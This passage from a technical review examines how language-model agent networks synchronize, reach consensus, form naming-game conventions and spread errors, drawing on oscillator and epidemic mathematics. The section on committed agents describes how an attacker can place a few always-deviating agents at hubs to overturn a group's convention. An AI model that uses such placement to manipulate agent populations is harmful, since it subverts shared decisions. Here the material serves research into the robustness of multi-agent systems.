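The same equations predict synchronization for spells between 0.104 and 2.421 time units, and again between 3.955 and 5.290, around three quarters of a turn. They leave out the third variable, z, so they don't prove that the full oscillators synchronize, but simulations of the full equations closely match the predictions. The second window depends on regular timing. When Jeter and Belykh switched the link at random instead, the oscillators synchronized in the first window but not in the second. The Kuramoto pair has no such windows because its lead is a single number, with no second variable where a difference could go uncorrected by the link.

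A changing network can synchronize better than any fixed network with the same total link strength. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Designing temporal networks that synchronize under resource constraints*, strengthened the links in one part of a network while weakening the others, then did the reverse. This helps if the master stability function bends downward where it crosses zero, because strengthening links then adds more stability than weakening them removes. Eleven oscillators stayed synchronized when the links changed at rate 1, but not when the links were fixed or changed at rate 100. Very fast changes have the same effect as fixed links of average strength, and with very slow changes the oscillators lose synchrony before the stronger links arrive.

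Zhang and Strogatz's result is easy to check by hand for systems that move in steps. In one of their examples, each step multiplies a small difference by 0.557 × (2.8 − λ) on average. The best fixed network has λ = 1 for every pattern, which gives 1.002, so differences slowly grow. If λ alternates between 1.3 and 0.7, the term in brackets alternates between 1.5 and 2.1. Its geometric mean is 1.775, compared with 1.8 for the fixed network, so the factor falls to 0.988 and differences fade. The switching speed doesn't matter here because the order of the factors doesn't change their product, so even links that change at every step don't act like their average.

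Zhang and Strogatz point out that step-by-step systems usually have no fast-switching limit, since the links can't change faster than the oscillators move.

### Do language-model agents fall into step?

Language-model agents also act in turns, so the fast-switching theorem doesn't cover them. Averaging might still be a fair approximation for agents that change only slightly per turn, but probably not for agents that rewrite their whole plan after one message. If two such agents are in contact only half the time, a designer can't assume the effect is the same as that of a permanent link at half the strength.

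These agents also have no rhythm of their own, since a language model computes nothing between calls and the software around it determines when it runs. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) models a network in which one randomly chosen agent updates at a time, which is equivalent to giving each agent an independent random timer. Many agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them on a schedule. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the usual interval is four hours or more, while *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used 20 minutes. Agents on the same timer could act at the same moment without influencing one another.

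Agents on Moltbook show little sign of synchronized activity. Of the 100 most active persistent agents in *Form Without Function* (2026), 99 acted at irregular intervals. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) compared the hours at which the 20 most active agents posted and commented. Each agent favored certain hours, but the average similarity between two agents' daily profiles was only 0.40, where 1 means identical. Neither analysis tested whether agents adjust their timing to one another.

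*Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) applies the Kuramoto model to teams of AI agents and finds that stronger coupling synchronizes them. Its simulation assumes the agents are oscillators, so it can't show that language models behave like oscillators.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) made the most direct measurement in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*. They placed 17 agents on a circle, and the simulation moved each one at its own speed. At every step, each agent read a description of the others' positions relative to its own and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to synchronize. At their own speeds alone, the fastest and slowest would have drifted 10 radians apart over the 100 steps.

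Whether the agents aligned depended on how the prompt presented their positions. Ezaki and colleagues scored alignment from 0 to 1, where 17 unrelated agents would typically score about 0.2, and counted 0.9 or more as synchronized. GPT-5.4 mini agents synchronized in all 12 runs with positive coupling when they read a summary of six numbers, but never when they read the same positions as a histogram. At the stronger coupling, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents synchronized in every run with histograms and in none with the summary. The coupling strength in the simulation was the same for both formats, so a designer can't infer the effective coupling between language-model agents from the network alone.

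All the agents in this experiment saw one another at every step. No experiment appears to have varied how fast the links between language-model agents switch and measured whether the agents synchronize, so any claim about how switching speed affects them is an inference from oscillators. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) includes a suitable task for such an experiment, in which agents score a point each time they all turn their lights on and another when they then all turn them off.

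Agents sometimes fall into an unwanted shared oscillation. In a group guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents running Qwen3 often noted in their reasoning that the group was oscillating, but they couldn't work out how to stop it because each had to allow for the possibility that the others were changing their behavior too.

Agents that act in step can also bring each other to a halt without exchanging any messages. *DPBench* (2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, in which agents around a table each need two forks and share one with each neighbor. If they all pick up one fork at the same moment, they all wait forever for the second. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that acted simultaneously, with a minimal prompt and no communication, deadlocked in all 20 runs. The deadlocks disappeared when the prompt included one extra paragraph with a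 rule that either made one agent act differently or set an order for picking up forks.

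## Do language-model agents obey the mathematics of consensus?

If agents averaged one another's views, the mathematics of consensus would predict both how fast they agree and what they agree on. In experiments with language models, its predictions are fairly accurate for speed but mostly wrong for the outcome. Nearly all these experiments use fixed networks, so applying their results to changing networks is an inference except where noted.

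### How fast they agree

With fixed weights, the speed of agreement depends on the second eigenvalue of the weight matrix W. When agents average, some patterns of disagreement keep their shape and change only in size, and the factor by which the size changes each round is an eigenvalue. In the migration example with fixed links, suppose A is 10 hours below B and C is 10 hours above B. After one round both distances are 5 hours, so this pattern has an eigenvalue of ½. If A and C agree and only B differs, one round removes the disagreement, so the eigenvalue is 0.

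Full agreement never changes, so it has an eigenvalue of 1. The next largest in absolute size, λ₂, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly. It halves every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. For λ₂ = ½ that is one round, and the gap between the three estimates did fall from 100 hours to 50 and then 25. Denser networks usually have a smaller λ₂.

When the links alternate, each round leaves one agent out, so that round's matrix has a second eigenvalue of 1. Disagreement would never fade if either matrix were used alone. The product of the two matrices, which covers a two-round cycle, has a second eigenvalue of ¼, so the agents converge at the same average speed as with fixed links. If the links don't change in a cycle, no single eigenvalue gives the speed.

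*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* tested the formula on fixed networks. Twenty copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and another model scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (for). In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve. Across 110 experiments with different values of λ₂, disagreement halved about as fast as the formula predicts.

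Part of this match probably comes from the prompts, which told each agent what percentage weight to give its own opinion. Those percentages help determine λ₂, so the experiment partly measured whether Gemini follows instructions. When the prompts omitted the percentages, the agents' final spread roughly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165. But in a different task, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) found that denser networks settled on a convention faster for three of four models.

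### Where they end up

Averaging predicts that a group settles on a weighted average of its starting opinions. In the Gemini experiments, this predicted the correct category of final opinion (for, neutral or against) 32 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups that started mostly in favor of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. Groups discussing veganism drifted toward approval.

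Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, looked for the missing ingredient. They had 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 argue about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and fitted several update rules to the results. The most useful addition to averaging was a pull toward a single opinion b, which all copies of a model share on a given topic:

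new view = s × own view + n × neighbors' average + p × b

The weights s, n and p add up to 1. Including the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent. Attachment to one's starting opinion added little, although other researchers have found that it helps describe some small groups.

For Qwen3 on climate change, the fitted weights were about 0.7 on the agent's own view, 0.1 on its neighbors and 0.2 on the pull, with b at 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. With these weights, disagreement halves every 3.1 time steps even if the network is split into parts that never communicate, because the pull moves every agent toward 0.54. If every agent hears every other agent, the halving time drops only to about 1.9 steps. Agents that run on the same model can therefore reach consensus with almost no influence on one another. In several of the nine combinations of model and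 topic, a rule without the neighbor term gave the most accurate predictions.

A weak pull could also explain why the Gemini agents agreed at the predicted speed but on the wrong opinion. If λ₂ is 0.8, a pull with a weight of 0.05 shortens the halving time from 3.1 rounds to 2.5, which is hard to notice in noisy data. But over 80 rounds, the same pull removes more than 98 percent of the starting average's influence.

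Training can change the opinion that agents move toward. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) found that two agents in dialogue quickly approached a shared opinion. Fine-tuning a model on strongly opinionated statements, including misinformation, shifted that opinion accordingly.

The second eigenvalue also doesn't account for errors that agents introduce as they work. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Parks and Alharthi (2026) had agents update a small record 12 times according to fixed rules. A chain, in which each agent passed its result to the next, accumulated about 1.7 times as much error as a star or a mesh. In the star and the mesh, four agents worked on each step and their answers were combined. Averaging four independent errors halves their typical size, so some difference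 is expected. But the star and the mesh also used more model calls per step, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

### Three assumptions and their tests

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) makes the most direct case against the classical theory. It measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise their confidence in a claim, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each prompt made it appear that the model had already stated a confidence level, then reported another participant's estimate and asked for an update. Dhayalkar computed the answer from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible number, which avoids sampling noise. Seven starting levels, seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims, plus controls without a peer, gave 73,080 measurements.

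| Assumption | What averaging predicts | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity: the new view lies between the agent's old view and its peer's | No exceptions | 22 to 68 percent of updates fell outside |
| Conservation: when two agents hear each other, their average stays the same | No change | The average moved by 0.07 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Content independence: the wording of a message doesn't affect its weight | The same outcome for every wording | The final group average differed by 0.12 to 0.43 between wordings |

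The weight an agent gives its peer is how far it moves toward the peer's view, divided by the initial distance between their views. If an agent at 20 percent hears 80 percent and moves to 50, the weight is ½. If it moves down to 10 instead, the weight is −1/6, which no averaging rule allows. The weight was negative in 5 to 24 percent of exchanges where the two views were at least 0.3 apart.

These figures overstate how often peers push agents out of range, because models also change their answers when merely asked to reconsider. The share of updates that left the range against this spontaneous drift was 4 to 13 percent for seven models and 38 percent for the smallest model.

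Moreau's theorem requires only one of the three assumptions, convexity, so only its failure threatens agreement itself. Dhayalkar observed this failure in groups of 12 real agents over eight rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest view, which averaging can never widen, grew in 6 to 26 percent of rounds, depending on the model. Each agent heard one neighbor per round, so the links in use changed, but only within a fixed underlying graph.

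To study larger groups, Dhayalkar turned each model's measurements into a formula and simulated 10,000 agents on 27 graphs for 30 rounds. Once other factors were accounted for, the graph's connectivity explained none of the remaining variation in the final average. In the groups of 12 real agents, changing the graph moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B ended at 0.73 and groups of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.14.

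The title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* overstates this evidence. If 10,000 agents with randomly placed starting views averaged perfectly, they would also end near their starting average on almost any connected graph. Finding that connectivity has no effect on the final average therefore can't distinguish language models from averaging agents. Connectivity would affect how long averaging agents took to get there, but Dhayalkar didn't test that.

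The starting average does distinguish them. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 should raise the final average by 0.4, but for seven of the eight models it rose by less than 0.2. This agrees with the Gemini experiments, in which the model and the topic also largely determined the outcome. The two studies seem to conflict mostly because one tested how quickly agents agree and the other tested what they agree on. Dhayalkar also uses an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, which is larger for better-connected networks, while the other study uses the λ₂ of the weight matrix, which is usually smaller for them.

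### When the network decides the outcome

Other experiments find that the network does change the outcome. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed with them on a yes-or-no question. The agents rarely switched answers when few peers disagreed, but switched much more often as disagreement rose through a narrow range. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically needed more than 70 percent disagreement to switch, and GPT-4o mini needed 40 to 50 percent.

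Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 100 Gemini agents on ten fixed networks and gave 20 of them the minority answer to a question about green energy. When the minority said No, all ten runs on a lattice of near neighbors reached consensus, but none of the runs on the fully connected network did. When the minority said Yes, every run on every network reached consensus, usually in four or five rounds.

The measured thresholds suggest why. On the fully connected network, each No agent sees about 81 percent of the others disagreeing, but turning a No into a Yes on such a question usually took at least 85 percent. On the lattice, some No agents have few allies nearby, so they switch and leave their neighbors more isolated. The threshold for a Yes agent was about 70 percent or less, so agents in a Yes minority faced enough disagreement to switch nearly everywhere. With thresholds, such local differences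 can lead to opposite outcomes, whereas averaging smooths them out.

The network's effect on agents' opinions can also depend on what the prompt tells them about their neighbors. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Each agent debated one randomly chosen neighbor per round, on networks that varied in how strongly links favored agents with the same opinion. The network affected the outcome for Llama 3.2 3B, while groups of Gemma 3 4B stayed close to their starting split on every network. When the prompt also showed how opinions were distributed among an agent's neighbors, the Gemma groups changed too, by an amount that depended on the network. An evenly split group moved toward agreement if there were many links between the two camps, but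 stayed split if there were none.

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents, that answered mathematics questions or responded to political statements. The links were fixed, and the prompt labeled each one friendly or unfriendly. In the simplest version of their rule, an agent chooses answer +1 over −1 with probability

σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

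where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, sⱼ is neighbor j's answer, Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly link and −1 for an unfriendly one, β is the strength of peer influence, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning. A version with separate strengths for the two kinds of link predicted GPT-4o mini agents' next answers on new graphs with 85 to 98 percent accuracy, on a scale where guessing gives 50. A rule that replaced the neighbors with the group average reached 51 to 73 percent.

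This is good evidence that the graph affects individual agents, although some of the advantage comes from knowing which links are unfriendly. The result doesn't depend on using small models, since the rule also did best for a mixed group of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash agents. The effect on accuracy varied with the kind of question. On mathematics problems, groups went from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse, whereas discussion led four of Dhayalkar's eight models to accept false claims.

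### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

Averaging and simple threshold rules usually assume that an agent responds to the share of its contacts that hold a view. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this assumption for post sharing. They simulated 1,000 agents, all running the small open model Mistral 7B, and used four political posts, two about migration, one about defunding the police, and one about gun rights. The prompt described a social-media user who tries to maximize engagement. It also included the post, the number of peers the user follows (k), and how many of them supported the post (m). The agent answered YES or NO to sharing it.

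A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. In each round, if more of an agent's contacts had shared since its last decision, it decided whether to share. Agents that declined could be asked again, but those that shared could not undo it. The agents had no memory, so prompts differed only in the post, the agent's number of contacts, k, and the number of those who had shared, m. Baumann and Starnini could therefore measure the probability of a YES, f(m,k), separately. They covered 147 values of k up to 155, with 200 queries for every pair of m and k, or about two million queries per post.

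An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts said YES to sharing a post at most 1 percent of the time. With the same fraction of sharers among 100 contacts, it said YES 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them had, roughly a third. With 152 contacts, it took 12 to 18, or about a tenth. The number of sharers needed therefore rises with the number of contacts while the fraction needed falls, so the agents follow neither a fixed-number nor a fixed-fraction rule. Earlier, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that most models follow a majority less strongly in larger groups.

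The content of the post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time if it was the gun-rights post and at most 23 percent of the time if it was any of the others.

To get from single decisions to a cascade, Baumann and Starnini calculated the probability that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have:

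F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k))

The product is the probability that the agent declined every time. An agent that says YES only 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of sharing within ten decisions, so repeated exposure can spread a post that most agents would decline when they first saw it. The calculation then starts from the initial sharers, finds how many more agents would share, and repeats until the number stops growing.

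These predictions closely matched full simulations on three kinds of fixed network. Baumann and Starnini point out that this is expected, because the agents respond only to what the measurement records. More informatively, the predictions fail badly when they ignore k. On a network with hubs, 6 to 15 percent of the agents had to share at the start, depending on the post, for the cascade to reach half the network. Averaging the response over all degrees led to a prediction that a tiny fraction would be enough. Only 11 percent of the agents had ten or more contacts, but their degrees made up 94 percent of the average, so the prediction treated ordinary agents as if they were as ready to share as hubs. For the gun-rights post on a sparse network, the same averaging erred in the other direction and failed to predict a cascade that reached most agents.

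### What rewiring would change

If an agent's response depends on how many contacts it has, rewiring can change its behavior even when the fraction of its contacts who have shared a post stays the same. Suppose an agent has 10 contacts, 2 of whom have shared a post, and then gains 90 more, 18 of whom have shared it. The fraction is still one in five, but the measured probability that the agent shares the post rises from at most 1 percent to at least 20 percent. If the agent instead swaps its 10 contacts for 10 others, 2 of whom have shared the post, the probability stays the same.

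This is an inference from fixed networks. Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts and rewired it to make the number of contacts increasingly unequal, keeping the average at seven. The error from ignoring degree grew from zero to between 17 and 30 percentage points of the population reached. But they rewired the network before each cascade and calculated the result from the measured responses. If links changed during a cascade, k would differ from one decision to the next, and the formula for F would have to use the current value each time. Agents with memory might also stick to an earlier refusal.

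More contacts may not always make agents easier to persuade. In the simplest rule of El and colleagues, influences add up. An agent with only friendly links and no leaning of its own would face a net pressure of 6 against sharing in the first case (2 for, 8 against) and 60 in the second (20 for, 80 against), so gaining contacts would make it less likely to share. The difference plausibly arises because El and colleagues' agents receive arguments from neighbors on both sides, while contacts who haven't shared a post say nothing against it. Baumann and Starnini also tested only one model and one prompt, so designers would need to measure the direction of the effect for their own agents. Designers could avoid most of the effect by rewiring while keeping each agent's number of links constant, which also rules out the extreme delays that rotating hubs can cause among averaging agents.

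## What happens when agents' partners are constantly reshuffled?

Rewiring can change whom an agent meets without changing how many links it has. In a fully reshuffled network, agents get new partners before every interaction, so no two agents build up a shared history. Researchers have used the naming game, a simple model of how a group without a leader settles on a convention, such as a name for a task, to test whether such histories matter.

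### How a convention forms

In the classical version, each agent keeps a list of words for the same thing. Two agents meet at random, and the speaker picks a word from its list. If the listener's list contains that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list.

Suppose agent A knows only the word "task" and agent B knows only "job". When A says "task" to B, B adds it. If A says it to B again, both keep only "task". But if B first hears "job" from C, B deletes "task", which undoes the effect of A's first message.

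Language models follow the rules of the Naming Game only roughly. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that a listener may reject a word that is on its list, or accept one that isn't and delete all the others.

Most experiments with language models use a variant in which both agents choose a word at the same time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), each agent gained 100 points if the two words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five games but did not say that the agent belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter by round 15.

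Ashery and colleagues traced how a Llama 3.1 agent used its memory when it could choose only between the letters Q and M. After one match with a partner, the agent nearly always repeated its letter. After one mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter at least 95 percent of the time. Two agents that chose different letters and immediately met again would therefore usually swap letters and mismatch again. On the third try, the agent that started with Q would pick M with probability 0.549, and the other would pick M with probability 0.848. Both would pick M about 47 percent of the time, and both would pick Q only 7 percent of the time. Agents without memories showed no clear preference for either letter, so a group can favor a convention that its members don't favor when tested alone.

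Critics objected that data leakage could explain these results, since the models may have learned about the game in training. The experimenters responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The dispute matters more for whether the agents invented their conventions than for how groups of such agents will behave.

### Replacing the model with a table

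Large groups of live models are expensive to run. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) avoided this expense in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by recording each model's behavior in advance. When agents choose between two words and have a memory of five games, there are only 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word, and simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities. The results closely matched those of live models. With ten words there would be about 10 billion states, so the method is practical only for very few words.

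Chance mattered less in larger groups, and above a certain size the same word won every time. Large groups could still agree because each agent met one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, by contrast, each agent read the opinions of all the others, and groups of more than about 80 GPT-4o agents were very unlikely to agree.

Two word pairs were exceptions, as large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old", or on "more" or "less". Flint and colleagues examined the equations for very large groups and found that agreement on either "more" or "less" is unstable, so a few deviations grow instead of dying out. For "young" and "old", agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is on the border between stable and unstable.

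### Lasting partners usually slow agreement

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues placed these simulated agents on four types of network. They used tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, eleven word pairs, and groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In one network, every agent could meet every other (a well-mixed population). In the sparsest, each agent had four fixed partners. Agents in the other two had at least four partners each. In one of these, all agents had nearly the same number of partners, while the other had hubs with up to 100 partners in a group of 10,000.

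Sparse networks slowed agreement for every model except Llama. With four fixed partners, QwQ agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as in a well-mixed population, depending on the word pair. With 16 partners they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference nearly disappeared. Llama showed no consistent pattern, and for three word pairs its agents agreed faster in sparser networks.

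These comparisons change the number of partners. To test the effect of keeping the same partners, Passaro and colleagues fully reshuffled the network with hubs. With reshuffling, 31 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair reached consensus faster, 8 took equally long and 3 took longer. The typical reduction in time was 14 percent, but for the ten slowest combinations it was 45 percent.

Passaro and colleagues suggest that agents that keep meeting each other settle on a local word, which then conflicts with words used elsewhere. Classical naming games show this more starkly. According to *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, agents on a grid form local areas of agreement that grow slowly at one another's expense. With 100 times as many agents, reaching agreement takes about 10,000 times as many games on a grid, but only about 1,000 times as many in a well-mixed population.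 In *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010), rival words survived in separate communities until the simulations ended, unless a few well-placed committed agents ended the split.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found similar divisions among live models. They gave 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three fixed partners each and ten letters to choose from. Networks with tight clusters kept more rival letters in use than networks with short paths between all agents. Longer memories made the clustered groups settle sooner into a lasting split.

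### When only lasting partners lead to agreement

The two difficult Llama pairs gave the opposite result. The table shows how often the groups in Passaro and colleagues' study reached consensus, defined as a match in more than 98 percent of recent games.

| Word pair | Well-mixed | Four fixed partners | Four reshuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young/old | Never | Always, at every group size | Never |
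| More/less | Never | 10 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, never in larger groups | Never |

On the nearly even network, agents also always agreed on young/old when the links were fixed, and never when they were reshuffled. Hubs largely prevented this benefit of fixed links. On the network with hubs, agents agreed on young/old in 7 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with larger groups.

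In smaller groups, fixed partners can greatly speed up consensus. With 200 agents and the more/less pair, consensus took an average of 87 rounds when each agent had four fixed partners and about 188,700 in a well-mixed population. A round is as many games as there are agents. For young/old, the averages were 51 and 2,160 rounds. The speed advantage gradually disappeared as each agent's number of fixed partners increased.

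Fixed links matter because they let one agent's memory become a useful predictor of its neighbor's. Suppose half the agents in a reshuffled network say "young" and half say "old". Each agent's next partner is a stranger, so its next game has about an even chance of a match, even if its last game was a match. When links are fixed, two neighbors that have just matched will both remember that game when they meet again, so they are likely to match next time. As their memories fill with matches, they become harder to sway. Areas of agreement can then form while the population as a whole is still divided.

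The reshuffled runs show that these correlations are necessary, because reshuffling kept every agent's degree and removed only the lasting partners. The runs don't show in detail how local agreement on young/old spreads to everyone, or why local agreement on more/less doesn't in large groups.

### What carries over exactly to changing networks

If every agent has the same number of links and all links are reshuffled before each game, any two agents are equally likely to play next. The population is then well mixed, whether each agent has four links or 400. As in the fast-switching theorem for oscillators, only the average network matters, and here it connects all agents equally. Passaro and colleagues derive the same result from their equations.

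The well-mixed results therefore predict the outcome of reshuffling such a network. In groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "he" won 95 percent of runs when each agent had four fixed partners, while "she" won every run in the well-mixed population. So reshuffling the four partners must make "she" win, even though the agents and their number of links stay the same.

This equivalence requires that agents respond only to the games they remember. It would fail for agents like Baumann and Starnini's, which reacted to how many contacts they had, or for agents that recognize individual partners. It also fails if agents play several games between reshuffles, because some pairs can then build a short history.

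Reshuffling doesn't make a network well-mixed if some agents have many more links than others, because an agent with 100 links still plays 25 times as often as an agent with four. Researchers have to measure the effect of reshuffling on these networks, as Passaro and colleagues did for the speed of consensus.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Passaro and colleagues measured the critical mass by starting with 10,000 agents whose memories contained only the established word, then making some of them always say the other word. The critical mass was the smallest share of such agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median over all models and word pairs, with each word in a pair tested as the established one.

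| Position of the committed agents | Network with hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

On the network with hubs, an attacker who picks the best-connected agents needs about a sixth as many agents as one who picks at random. Because hubs take part in more games, the committed agents need no special arguments or hidden instructions.

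Results vary widely around the medians. With random placement, QwQ agents gave up one word of the gay/straight pair when 1.3 percent of agents were committed to the other, but overturning the opposite convention took 99 percent. Ashery and colleagues had already found critical masses from 2 to 67 percent among live models in well-mixed groups. The model and the words can therefore matter more than the network. When there are more than two words, attackers may also be able to move a group to a third word first and then to the word they want.

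Passaro and colleagues measured critical mass only on fixed networks, but the exact equivalence also gives the values for agents with four reshuffled partners. Randomly placed committed agents must typically make up 13 percent of a Phi-4 population with fixed partners to overturn the word that a well-mixed group prefers, and 29 percent when partners are reshuffled. The share rises from 12 to 17 percent for GPT-4o and barely changes for QwQ. Reshuffling makes Llama's conventions easier to overturn, lowering the share from 31 to 24 percent.

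For uneven networks that keep changing, the available evidence comes from the classical game. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, studied agents that differ in how often they speak. In each step, every active agent contacts one random agent, and then all links disappear. Only the listener updates its list. If a share p of the agents is committed to the new word, the share y that still knows only the old word can stay constant above zero only if

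3y² − 4(1 − p)y + (1 + p)² = 0

This equation has a solution only if p² − 14p + 1 is at least 0, which means p can be at most 7 − 4√3, or about 7.2 percent. Just below this threshold, about 62 percent of agents can know only the old word indefinitely, but just above it the old word eventually disappears. Counting the agents that still use the old word might therefore give little warning. If both speaker and listener update their lists, the threshold in a well-mixed population is about 9.8 percent, according to *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013).

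Differences in activity don't change the 7.2 percent threshold if the committed agents are chosen at random. But if they are the most active agents, Mistry and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.1 percent. In their simulations with 10,000 agents, it was about 0.2 percent, or 20 agents. Constantly changing partners therefore offers little protection against committed agents that talk far more than others. Limiting how many messages each agent can send would probably help more, although this is an inference from rule-based agents.

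### Between lasting and reshuffled partners

Passaro and colleagues tested only the two extremes of rewiring speed. Many agent networks, including the one in Alisch and colleagues' simulated world, rewire at speeds between them. No experiment with language models appears to have varied rewiring speed in a naming game, so the evidence again comes from simpler agents.

Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera (2011), in *Consensus in networks of mobile communicating agents*, simulated 100 agents moving around a square, where every agent within a certain distance of a speaker heard its word. When agents moved fast, the group behaved much like a fully reshuffled one. When they moved slowly and could hear only nearby agents, clusters quickly agreed on different words, which then competed as agents moved between clusters. The time to consensus was proportional to 1/v², where v is the agents' speed, so halving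 the speed quadrupled the time. If each message reached most of the group, speed made no difference.

Real contacts can slow agreement even though they change constantly. Maity, Manoj and Mukherjee (2012), in *Opinion formation in time-varying social networks*, simulated the naming game on records of who stood near whom among 113 conference attendees, updated every 20 seconds. Several words were still in use after 100,000 games. When they merged all the contacts into one fixed network (the union graph), consensus came within 10,000 games. Part of the difference came from newcomers, who brought new words or had yet to learn the old ones. Groups that mostly met among themselves also kept their own words. When Maity and colleagues randomized the contacts in each interval, the game behaved as it does on a fixed random network.

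Committed agents can also benefit from changing partners. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), ordinary agents adopted the convention they saw most often around them, and committed agents sometimes swapped places with a neighbor. Committed agents that stayed put had to make up about 25 percent of the population to tip it to a new convention, but even a little movement reduced this share roughly tenfold.

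On a grid where each agent has four neighbors and no memory, an ordinary agent switches only if at least three neighbors hold the new convention. Committed agents rarely surround an ordinary agent if they are evenly spread out and never move, but if they move, they sometimes gather around one by chance. In most settings even small committed minorities eventually won, so the share of committed agents needed to spread the new convention also depends on how much time they have. Longer memories raised that share because agents kept counting the old convention after their neighbors had switched.

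## When does a changing network spread errors, and when does it stop them?

Committed agents never change their convention, but an agent that has adopted an error can drop it, for example when a test fails or another agent corrects it, and can adopt it again later. An error therefore lasts only if agents pass it on at least as fast as they drop it. Epidemiologists study the same balance for infections that people can catch repeatedly, and have derived thresholds that determine when such infections persist in changing networks. These thresholds are mathematical results about very simple agents, while nearly all measurements with language models come from fixed networks.

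### Multiplying the rounds

Suppose that in each round, an agent with the error passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. While the error is rare, agents hardly ever receive it from two sources at once, so the probabilities simply add up:

s(t+1) = [(1 − δ)I + βA(t)] s(t)

Here s(t) lists each agent's probability of having the error in round t. The matrix A(t) has a 1 wherever one agent reads another in that round and a 0 elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

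If the links repeat in a cycle, the product of the matrices in brackets gives the effect of a whole cycle. *Virus Propagation on Time-Varying Networks* (Prakash, Tong and colleagues, 2010) shows that the error dies out exponentially fast if the largest eigenvalue of this product is below 1, which was the first explicit threshold for such networks. *Analytical computation of the epidemic threshold on temporal networks* (Valdano, Ferreri and colleagues, 2014) derives the same threshold by treating every agent in every round as a separate point in one large fixed network. It also gives the growth factor per round, which for a cycle of T rounds is the T-th root of that eigenvalue.

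In this example, three agents are connected in a line, A–B–C, by two-way links, and β and δ are both 0.3. The last column of the table shows how small β must be for the error to die out when δ stays at 0.3.

| Links | Growth per round | Error dies out if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Both links in every round | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| Only A–B, in every round | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| A–B for ten rounds, then B–C for ten | 0.94 | 0.37 |
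| Both links at half strength | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| A–B and B–C in alternate rounds | 0.90 | 0.47 |

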